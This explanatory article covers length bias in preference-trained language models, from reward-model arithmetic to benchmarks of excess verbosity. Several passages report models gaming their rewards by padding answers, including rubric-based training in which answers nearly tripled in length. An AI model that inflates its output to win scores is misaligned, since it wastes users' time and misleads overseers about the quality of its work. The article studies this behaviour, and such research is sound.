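# Length bias in helpfulness-trained language models and its consequences for professional work

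## How models are trained to be helpful, and what counts as too much text

Length bias is the tendency of a person or program grading answers to score a longer answer higher even when its content is no better. The term is mostly used in discussing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train these models on judgments about which of two answers is preferable. If those judgments favor longer answers, the model may learn to favor them too. People who use these models at work then need to know whether they can rely on them to stop when more text no longer helps.

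Three claims need separate evidence: that the scoring models used in training favor longer answers, that commercial chatbots write too much, and that chatbots are the reason professional documents are long. A developer can train a model with a biased scorer and still release one that writes tersely, and lawyers wrote long memoranda well before chatbots were available.

### From preferences to a trained model

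Developers first train a language model on a large body of web text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model does not reliably answer questions. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore train it further, in stages known together as post-training. In instruction fine-tuning, they show it example questions with good answers. They also adjust it toward the answers people prefer, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods. More recently, they have added reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and about tastes that are hard to quantify.

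RLHF starts from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one the rater preferred. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so some 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons. The contractors who supplied the training labels agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

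Each comparison records which answer was chosen, but not why. The label is the same whether a contractor picked the longer answer because it contained a fact the other lacked or because it looked thorough. Labels can also come from sources other than hired people. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained on three datasets: one with human labels, one with labels from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and one in which the worse answers came from a model given prompts such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

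Developers cannot put every answer a model produces during training in front of a person. They fit a reward model instead, usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that gives each answer a single number. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and a score has no meaning on its own. The chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73% when the gap is one point and 88% when it is two, while equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. The developer fits the reward model by making the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means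 minimizing the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all the pairs.

Raters' preference for longer answers can carry over into a reward model's scores. In a made-up case, raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 times in 100. The score gap that best fits their choices is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points in favor of the longer answer. The formula has no term for length, so this premium comes from the raters' choices. Its size in real reward models has to be measured.

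In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well, subject to a penalty:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the instruction-tuned model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was fitted on. Without the penalty, the language model would drift toward text that scores well without being good. The penalty discourages every kind of change and has no separate term for length.

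How much the penalty restrains the model depends heavily on β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution of this problem. In that solution, the ideal model's probability for an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, the invented gap of 0.41 would multiply the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by about sixty. Training in practice only approximates that solution, but the arithmetic explains how a slight preference for longer answers among raters could become a marked one in a model.

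Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization from this solution. The method skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The reward is only implicit, and equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the starting model's.

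### Length, information and excess

None of this settles how long an answer should be. Suppose a compliance officer at a bank asks a model whether the bank must check a client's identity again. The model might answer in 10 words that it must, before the next transfer. It might write a 400-word page that gives the rule, its exception and the fact about the client that determines which applies. Or it could write a nine-page, 3,600-word memo with the history of the rule, a comparison with two other countries, several ways of handling the client and a closing summary that repeats the first page.

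Length is the number of words, characters or tokens in a text. Information is what the reader can learn from the text that they did not already know. The memo is nine times as long as the page but holds less than nine times the information, because its summary repeats what came before. It still holds more than the page, because it includes the history of the rule, which the officer had never read. A preference for longer answers is therefore not necessarily a bias. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize when longer answers are more informative. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 analysis in which Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they carry more information. Even if they are right, the reader may have no use for the additional information.

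To call an answer too long, one needs something to compare it with. Borisov and colleagues use the minimal sufficient answer, by which they mean the shortest one that gets the facts right, reads clearly and leaves out nothing an ordinary user needs. Excess length is whatever goes beyond it:

excess length = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal sufficient answer)

The measure counts characters so that models which split text into tokens differently can be compared. It counts only the text beyond a minimal sufficient answer, because total length would lump necessary content together with surplus. If the one-page answer is the minimal sufficient one for the compliance officer, the memo has an excess of 3,200 words. The one-line answer has an excess of zero, and so would a wrong one-line answer, because the measure deliberately excludes correctness. A low figure therefore doesn't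 show that an answer is good.

The baseline is also the weak point, because Borisov and colleagues chose prompts with an obvious short answer. These were requests for a capital city or a single shell command, or a bare "help", to which the right reply is a brief question. They trimmed each baseline until any further cut would have made it inadequate, and rewrote or dropped prompts when their reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. A question about re-verifying a client might have been rewritten or dropped too, because the answer depends on what the officer is going to do with it.

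Whether a text is too long depends on the reader's purpose as well as its word count. If the officer is clearing a queue and has already established that the exception does not apply, ten words are enough, and the one-page answer is 390 words too long. If the officer is instead building a file for a supervisor who may ask in two years why the bank decided as it did, the answer should include the history of the rule and the reasons for rejecting the other options. The shortest sufficient answer might then run to 3,000 words, and the memo, though unchanged, would be only slightly too long.

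Users usually give the model a question without saying why they need the answer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says that the company's models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand human intentions. To choose a suitable length, a model therefore has to infer which of these officers sent the question, or ask.

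Volume is the total output over a piece of work, including extra documents, options, revisions and turns as well as the length of each answer. It can grow even when no single answer is too long. For example, a bank officer might get a page of the right length that ends with an offer to draft the letter to the client. The officer accepts, asks for a softer version, then wants a checklist for colleagues and a note for the file. Even if each item is as short as it could be, the officer has nine pages by the end of the afternoon. A benchmark of single questions with single answers, such as the one from Borisov and colleagues, cannot measure this growth. Counting surplus words also cannot show whether the bank needed the checklist, because that depends on the work.

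When to stop depends on the marginal value of each further passage, which is what it adds to the reader's decision or task minus the effort of reading and checking it. For the officer who only has to decide, the paragraph on the exception has a high marginal value because it takes a minute to read and could reverse the answer. The comparison with two other countries may be accurate and entirely new to the officer, but its marginal value can still be negative, because it cannot change what the bank does and someone has to look up the foreign rules before the memo is filed. Marginal value also does not always fall steadily through a memo. The most important sentence may be a note on page eight that the rule changes next month, and an officer who stopped reading at the first useless paragraph would miss it.

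### Who scores length

The phrase "the AI scores length as helpful" doesn't distinguish between the model, the people who rate its answers, and the company that instructs them. Human raters usually choose between answers to questions that other people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's labelers had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what the user wanted, so their view of a good answer could differ from the user's. Unlike the officer, a rater also does not have to act on the nine-page memo or sign it. OpenAI did not ask its labelers to favor length, and its instructions for the final evaluations listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. Any preference for length in those ratings would therefore have gone against the instructions.

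The reward model gives each answer a numerical score during training, and the officer never deals with it. A model judge is a language model that a developer or researcher uses to grade or compare answers, often to find out whether training has worked, and sometimes to supply the preference labels for training. Its biases can differ from the reward model's, but it is worse if they match, because a judge with the same bias toward length would rate a more long-winded model as an improvement. Singhal and colleagues, who used OpenAI models in place of human evaluators, warned that this method of evaluation might itself have a length bias.

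The released model that the officer uses produces text, and the user sees no score. Saying that it "scores length as helpful" is shorthand for saying that its training rewarded longer answers. Even if the developer used direct preference optimization, recovering the implicit reward would require probabilities from both the trained model and its starting point, which a chat user does not have. A long answer is also weak evidence about the reward, because it may reflect the examples used in instruction fine-tuning or the way the officer phrased the question. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of post-training, and the developers of the most complex models have not published the full details.

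## Why training rewards longer answers

Length bias can grow at each stage of RLHF. Raters choose the longer answer somewhat more often than the shorter one, and the reward model fitted to their choices may rely on length more heavily than they did. Optimizing the language model against that reward model can increase the bias further, because adding words often raises the score more easily than improving the content does. Commercial developers rarely publish their preference data or reward models, so most of the evidence comes from open models that researchers trained themselves.

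### How a small preference grows

Suppose a reward model judges content correctly but also adds 0.002 points for every word. It scores two answers, with all the numbers invented:

| | Quality | Words | Premium for length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 150 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Answer B | 1.8 | 400 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

On quality alone, answer B scores 0.2 points below answer A, so the probability that a rater prefers B under the Bradley-Terry formula is 1 / (1 + exp(0.2)), or 0.45. The length premium adds half a point for B's 250 extra words, which puts B 0.3 points ahead and raises the probability to 0.57. With that premium, B would outscore A even if its content were worth only 1.6 points.

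Training magnifies the modest shift from 0.45 to 0.57 through the factor exp(reward/β) in Rafailov and colleagues' solution. If a starting model is equally likely to write A or B and β is 0.1, training on quality alone would lead it to choose B over A about 12% of the time. Training on the biased scores would raise that to about 95%.

The model can also write a longer version of A. Adding 100 words earns 0.2 points, as much as the difference in quality between A and B. The model might need a fact it does not have to earn those points through better content, but it can add a closing summary to almost any answer.

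In real preference data the imbalance is often small. Singhal and colleagues checked how often the longer answer was the preferred one in their three datasets. With no imbalance, the figure would be 50%. It was 55.7% in WebGPT (human labels), 59.6% in Stack (StackExchange upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (answers made worse by prompting).

The reward models fitted to this data relied on length much more than you would expect from those figures. Singhal and colleagues took eight answers to the same prompt and measured the correlation between length and score, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. It averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. Yet the WebGPT reward model picked the answer people had preferred only 61.5% of the time, about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

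To find out why reward models favor longer answers, researchers tracked how confident each model was about each pair of answers during training. For most pairs the confidence stayed close to zero, so the model had barely learned to tell the two answers apart. In most of the pairs it was confident about, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer. A plausible reason is that what makes an answer good varies from question to question, while length can be measured the same way in any answer.

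*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes length as a confounder. Longer answers tend to contain more of what raters want, so length correlates with the labels even though raters weren't choosing answers for their length. A reward model that relies on length still scores well on the usual test, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, because length predicts the labels in those pairs too. Relying on length fails later, when the language model starts producing long answers without the content that made long answers good in the original data.

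### What Singhal and colleagues found in 2023

Singhal and colleagues ran the fullest test of this account three years ago. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, ran RLHF on each dataset, and compared the results with the starting model. They then repeated the training with a reward that ignored content. This reward was highest at a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell the further an answer was from that target.

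| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each band. If training had improved the content, a 120-token answer written after training should outscore one written before. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain was not due to length. This estimate is uncertain because the answers had grown so much that few from before and after training fell into the same band. In a second run, where a stronger drift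 penalty held the average to 120 tokens, length still accounted for most of the gain, and the share not due to length was 15%.

Stack is the exception because more than half of its reward gain came from something other than length. That share was slightly higher, at 56.5%, under the stronger penalty. Singhal and colleagues give two possible reasons. The starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length allowed, so they had little room to grow. Answers to technical questions may also have more qualities besides length that a reward model can detect. If the second reason is right, the bias should be weaker wherever good and bad answers are easy to tell apart.

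The length-only results reflect worst on RLHF as it was then practiced, because a reward based only on length did about as well as one fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons. However, the judges were OpenAI models used in place of people, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that model judges ranked longer medical answers higher. Length alone was not always enough to win, though. When Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

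In other models, answers lengthened by very different amounts. Shen and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF from three starting models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, a set of human comparisons of chatbot replies. Average length rose by about a third in one model (from 513 to 689), 7% in another and 2% in the third. On a fixed set of answers, the reward model behind the largest increase had the weakest correlation between length and score (0.18), and the one behind the smallest increase had the strongest (0.39). This correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much training will lengthen a model's answers.

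The drift penalty can matter more. Shen and colleagues also trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, once with the penalty and once without. The average summary length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model trained with the penalty 58% of the time.

### Why simple fixes fell short

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop answers from growing longer during RLHF. They tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model, left long answers out of the updates, deducted points for length, and rescaled the rewards to steady the training. On WebGPT, the methods that worked cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The simulated judges preferred these shorter answers to those from standard RLHF in 45% to 49% of comparisons, so the extra tokens, roughly 100 per answer, had made little difference to the judges' preferences. But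 with all of these methods, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and their reward scores were lower than under standard RLHF. Deducting points for length often stopped the reward from rising, and they could report results for it on only one dataset.

They also balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until, at each length difference, the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between length and the reward model's score from 0.72 to −0.13. It also cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of what the model had learned from WebGPT was evidently length, although balancing also left it with fewer examples to learn from.

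Balancing worked on Stack. The reward model's accuracy fell there too, from 70% to 61.9%, but the language model trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. The simulated judges preferred these answers to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the balanced data no longer favored longer answers. The bias therefore can't come only from longer answers winning more often in the data.

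Another method added pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to a different one. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy. But the trained models did not reliably write shorter answers. WebGPT answers averaged 139 tokens, compared with 230 under standard RLHF, but Stack answers were as long as before and RLCD answers grew from 94 tokens to 112. Researchers have since developed more elaborate corrections, some of which have side effects.

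### Reward models since 2023

The 2023 figures can't be carried over to current systems, because Llama-7B is far weaker than the models people use in 2026 and developers now know about length bias. But reward models fitted in the standard way still show this bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) reported a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a reward model built on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. A straight-line relationship with length would account for about 28% of the variation in that model's scores (0.533 squared).

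In Li and colleagues' training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt. They conclude that the standard fitting method is itself prone to learning a "longer is better" rule. The averages do not prove this, because a few very long rejected answers could raise the rejected average even if the longer answer won most pairs. The 0.533 figure also may not be due entirely to bias. It covers a whole benchmark, and if some kinds of question draw answers that are both longer and better, length and score will rise together even with a fair scorer.

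The correlation between answer length and reward score can be much weaker among answers to the same prompt than across different prompts. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models. Across a whole benchmark, the correlation was 0.611 for a model from 2023 and 0.267 for one of the current leaders. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, on a different set of prompts, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. The same-prompt comparison is closer to RLHF, where the language model learns which of its possible answers to a given prompt scores best.

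Fein and colleagues also varied length while keeping the answer correct. For each school mathematics problem, they collected a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a version of the correct one stretched to about 480 words. A fair reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. The older model did no better than chance with the short correct solution but chose the stretched one at a high rate. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that reward models, at least open ones, favor longer answers.

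Where the bias persists, its strength varies with the length of the answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, then trained a small network to predict its scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly below 100 tokens and more slowly and unevenly between 100 and 200. Beyond 200 tokens, the researchers could not distinguish the relationship from noise.

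In English, 200 tokens is roughly 150 words, the length of answer A in the invented example. On this curve, B's 250 extra words would bring no reliable gain, and A would probably win. A fixed premium per word describes the growth from one line to a paragraph better than the growth from one page to nine. But the length at which the effect fades probably depends on the data. Replies in the Anthropic dataset tend to be short, so the reward model was trained on few long ones. Li and colleagues used pairs several times longer and still found a strong overall correlation.

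Zhao and colleagues also report their reward model's accuracy by length. It agreed with the human label 71% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one and only 59% when it was the shorter. Any scorer that uses length as a clue is likely to show some gap, because the longer answer won more often in this data. Relying on length becomes harmful once training has taught the language model to write long answers whether or not the content requires them.

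Training on rubrics can reward length, as comparisons between answers do. Some developers now use these lists of criteria, which a model judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers nearly tripled in length during such training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, such as a particular warning or fact, but there was essentially no such link for criteria that require something to be absent. The paper does not claim that the rubrics caused the growth, but a plausible mechanism is that each added sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and rarely loses a point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, lists exploitation through writing style, especially length, as the most common form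 and notes that it persists across training methods.

### Whether people prefer longer answers

The raw counts suggest that raters slightly prefer longer answers. WebGPT has a small imbalance in that direction, and in the Anthropic test data that Zhao and colleagues used, the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs, shorter in 40%, and equal in length in the rest. These counts don't show why raters chose as they did.

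The best recent evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practicing lawyers judged answers to 30 tasks of the kind that large US law firms handle, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and similar respects. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the result could reflect quality, length or both.

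To separate the two, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, for example, the new version had about 1,400. The share of comparisons in which the lawyers chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. With so few lawyers, the size of the drop is uncertain (95% confidence interval 11 to 41 percentage points).

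Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L the advantage from length, both in percentage points, then:

50 + Q + L = 70.3  
50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length is therefore associated with about two-thirds of the original advantage. If the answers were equally long, the lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time.

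Not all of the 13.3 points should be called bias. A model that has to write 1,400 words where it had written 600 may well add useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate substance from length. But in the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the longer, higher-level answer about as often when the gap was under 340 words (64%) as when it was over 960 (66%), which fits a rule of thumb better than careful weighing of content. They also worked fast, with a median of just under two minutes per comparison. A lawyer who had to sign the document would presumably read it more closely, and might then value the extra pages more or less.

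### Length or information

Hu and colleagues argue that raters who choose longer answers may just be choosing the more informative ones. Zhao and colleagues partly concede this, noting that people often prefer a thorough explanation to a brief, vague one, and that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero.

A direct test of length bias is to lengthen an answer without adding content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this with 100 questions that users had asked chatbots. They had a model rewrite each answer to be wordier, then rewrite the wordy version to be plain, so that both answers being compared were rewrites. The reward models and model judges they tested preferred the wordy version 60.1% of the time. They ran similar tests on lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The five features' average correlation was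 −0.12 with human raters' choices and 0.36 with a reward model's choices. These averages do not isolate length, but they suggest that models can favor surface features that people don't.

The wordy versions sometimes added information. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the plain answer is that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could learn something from it even though it is badly written, so the 60.1% probably overstates the preference for pure padding. The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues isolates length better because the lengthened solution reaches the same answer. In that test, the direction of the bias depended on the reward model.

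The content of longer answers also gives the objection some support. For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two researchers labeled the contents of 500 answers from ten models. Most of the text was either the minimal answer or additional information, while about 18% was irrelevant and about 5% was conversational filler. Raters who prefer longer answers are therefore often getting more information, though not always information the reader needs.

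Even if length is a fair sign of information in the preference data, it can stop being one during training. Singhal and colleagues ran their length-only reward with and without the drift penalty. With the penalty, the RLCD model averaged 98 tokens and beat the starting model in 64% of comparisons. They attribute this to the penalty discouraging repetitive text, so that the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the answers averaged 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%, even though the judges may have been inclined to favor length.

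## How much unnecessary text current models produce

To show that today's chatbots write too much, researchers have to examine the chatbots' own answers. For simple questions, researchers can write the shortest sufficient answer and measure how much longer the chatbot's answer is. For professional work, they rely on less exact comparisons, such as with an expert's answer to the same question, a shorter answer that scores as well, or a trimmed version of the chatbot's answer.

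### Simple questions

Borisov and colleagues published YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts, in January 2026. Sixty of the prompts, such as a row of dots or the number 42, contain too little to act on and usually call for a brief question in return. Another 126 ask for one well-known fact, and 118 ask for a single command or line of code.

The score for each prompt is the answer's excess length in characters. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. Suppose a model replies, "George Orwell wrote 1984, a dystopian novel published in 1949." That reply has 62 characters, so its score is:

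max(0, 62 − 13) = 49

Borisov and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, because they expected almost any chatbot to get these facts and commands right. They took each model's median score in each category, so that a few very long answers would not dominate, and averaged the three medians into an index. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, had medians of 18, 36 and 14 excess characters, which gave it an index of about 23 characters, or roughly four words. That made it the least wordy of the 76 models, some of which are counted twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. The table gives the median excess characters for six of the models.

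| | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 | 333.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Borisov and colleagues describe the spread between models as an order of magnitude. The highest score is about 63 times the lowest, but without the ten tersest and ten wordiest models, the index runs from 97 to 518 characters. A model in the middle of the ranking scores about 274 characters, or two or three sentences more than the question needed.

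The unnecessary text is often accurate. When asked for the largest planet, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro added its diameter and some comparisons with other planets. Gemini 3 Flash's reply to "42" included the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow and a baseball player's shirt number. A model can also be terse in one category and wordy in another. GPT-5 had a median excess of 8.5 characters on single facts, the lowest of any model, but 272.5 on unclear input.

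Newer models were only slightly wordier. Among the 57 with a known release date, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. With this many models, a correlation at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Among OpenAI's larger models, the index rose from 51 for GPT-4 to 252 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 87 for GPT-5.2.

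YapBench covers only trivial prompts, such as who wrote *1984*, and few people ask a chatbot such questions at work. Borisov and colleagues also sent the prompts without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat product adds before the user's message, so people using the ChatGPT or Claude apps may get answers of a different length. The team is a small group around one company, tabularis.ai, and set the baselines by internal review. It gives the baseline for the freezing point of water as "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. That difference is only two characters, but reviewers could easily differ by hundreds of words on a question that needs a two-page answer. The newest models in these results date from late 2025, and the benchmark doesn't test why any of the models wrote more than necessary.

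### Professional questions

The most useful measurement on long professional answers comes from law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law. Practicing attorneys wrote the questions, along with a reference answer and grading criteria for each. The models could search the web and case law before answering. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion and its citations passed verification.

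| | Average words | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys' reference answers | 536 | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 350 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 990 | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 2,320 | 38.5% |

Only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys, and it was the least accurate of the 13 models. Nobody had trimmed the attorneys' answers to the minimum, so the shortest sufficient answer may be even shorter. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fully correct on well under half the questions, so many of its answers were more than four times as long as the attorneys' and still lacked something a lawyer would need.

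Across the 13 models, those that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Drozdov and colleagues attribute this to stronger models also being wordier, and the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports their explanation. Claude wrote about 1,330 more words per answer, but GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate, by a margin that could be due to chance.

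Drozdov and colleagues also read some of the answers to see what the extra text contained. They found section headings, explanations of undisputed parts of a statute, and background the question did not require. The attorneys, by contrast, stated the conclusion and the controlling authorities directly. This finding rests on the public sample of only five questions. A supervising lawyer might also want each element of the statute covered, including the uncontested ones.

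*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026) compares two model families' answers to the same questions, which graders scored against a list of criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 230 characters per answer and Claude Sonnet 5 about 520, yet both averaged about 0.87 out of 1. Among answers to the same question, however, longer ones tended to score higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because an answer that met more of the criteria usually needed more words.

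In medicine, some researchers deduct points for length instead of writing a baseline for each question. OpenAI's HealthBench tests grade answers to health questions against rubrics, and the adjusted score is:

adjusted score = raw score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

On the HealthBench Hard questions, the length adjustment subtracts 7.84 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores of 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers average about 1,700 characters, and 25.25 for KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers average about 4,100. Reversing the adjustment gives raw scores of roughly 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42 for KMed-31B, so KMed-31B was slightly ahead before the adjustment and 16 points behind after it.

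The 2,000-character mark is the same for every question, so it can't show whether a particular answer was too long, and it is probably too low for some clinical questions. *MDIA* (2026) reports how a system of several cooperating models scored on 525 HealthBench Professional questions, grouped by length of answer. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 because they left out details the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. Answers in the longest of these groups were roughly 2,000 characters longer than those in the middle group and scored only 0.03 higher, though the questions in each group may have differed in difficulty.

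Shortening a model's answers and grading the result gives another rough estimate. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tested a method for making three open models stop earlier on 330 questions. The method removed 47.6% of the tokens, and the average quality score fell from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. Cutting answers off at the same length lowered the score to 6.46. So nearly half the text added little to quality, but only if the model finished its answer properly.

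Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* gives coding agents 36 programming problems that grow in stages, so each agent has to extend its own earlier code. Its verbosity score is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. At their highest effort settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.158 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.240, compared with 0.497 for the older GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.481 for Claude Opus 4.7. The improvement is uneven, since GPT-6 Sol scored 0.363. The absolute figures are doubtful because the leaderboard lists the share of lines matching wasteful patterns as 0.826 for the same GPT-6 Astra run, and a combined share can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the scores were calculated the same way for every model, some of the newest models write noticeably less verbose code, though the benchmark doesn't test whether their prose is also less verbose.

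### Causes other than preference training

None of these measurements shows that preference training caused the unnecessary text. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with RLHF, yet it was the tersest model in YapBench, which is evidence against a simple version of that explanation. Several other causes are plausible, and more than one may affect the same model.

Models may pad their answers when they are unsure. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with answers of one to three words and told them to reply as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose 29.4% of the time, averaged over five datasets (the 50.4% in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's result on only one dataset). Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, 13.6%.

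Zhang and colleagues call this behavior verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. One model, when asked for the size of a dataset, replied "It is very large". Another was asked which costumes some teenagers wore in a story and answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other replies repeated the question or added unrequested detail or formatting. On average, concise replies contained 12 percentage points more of the correct answer than verbose ones, although verbose replies did better for a few models and datasets.

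Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty from the probabilities the models assigned to their words, and found that longer replies had higher uncertainty. They suggest that when no informative first word stands out, the model begins with a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence.

The correlation between uncertainty and length doesn't show that one causes the other, since a hard question could increase both. A finding about four-token replies also may not apply to a nine-page memo. Uncertainty probably doesn't explain most of the surplus on YapBench's factual questions, where models correctly name Jupiter as the largest planet and add its diameter anyway. Preference training could still contribute to the correlation, if it taught models to give longer answers when uncertain instead of stating the uncertainty.

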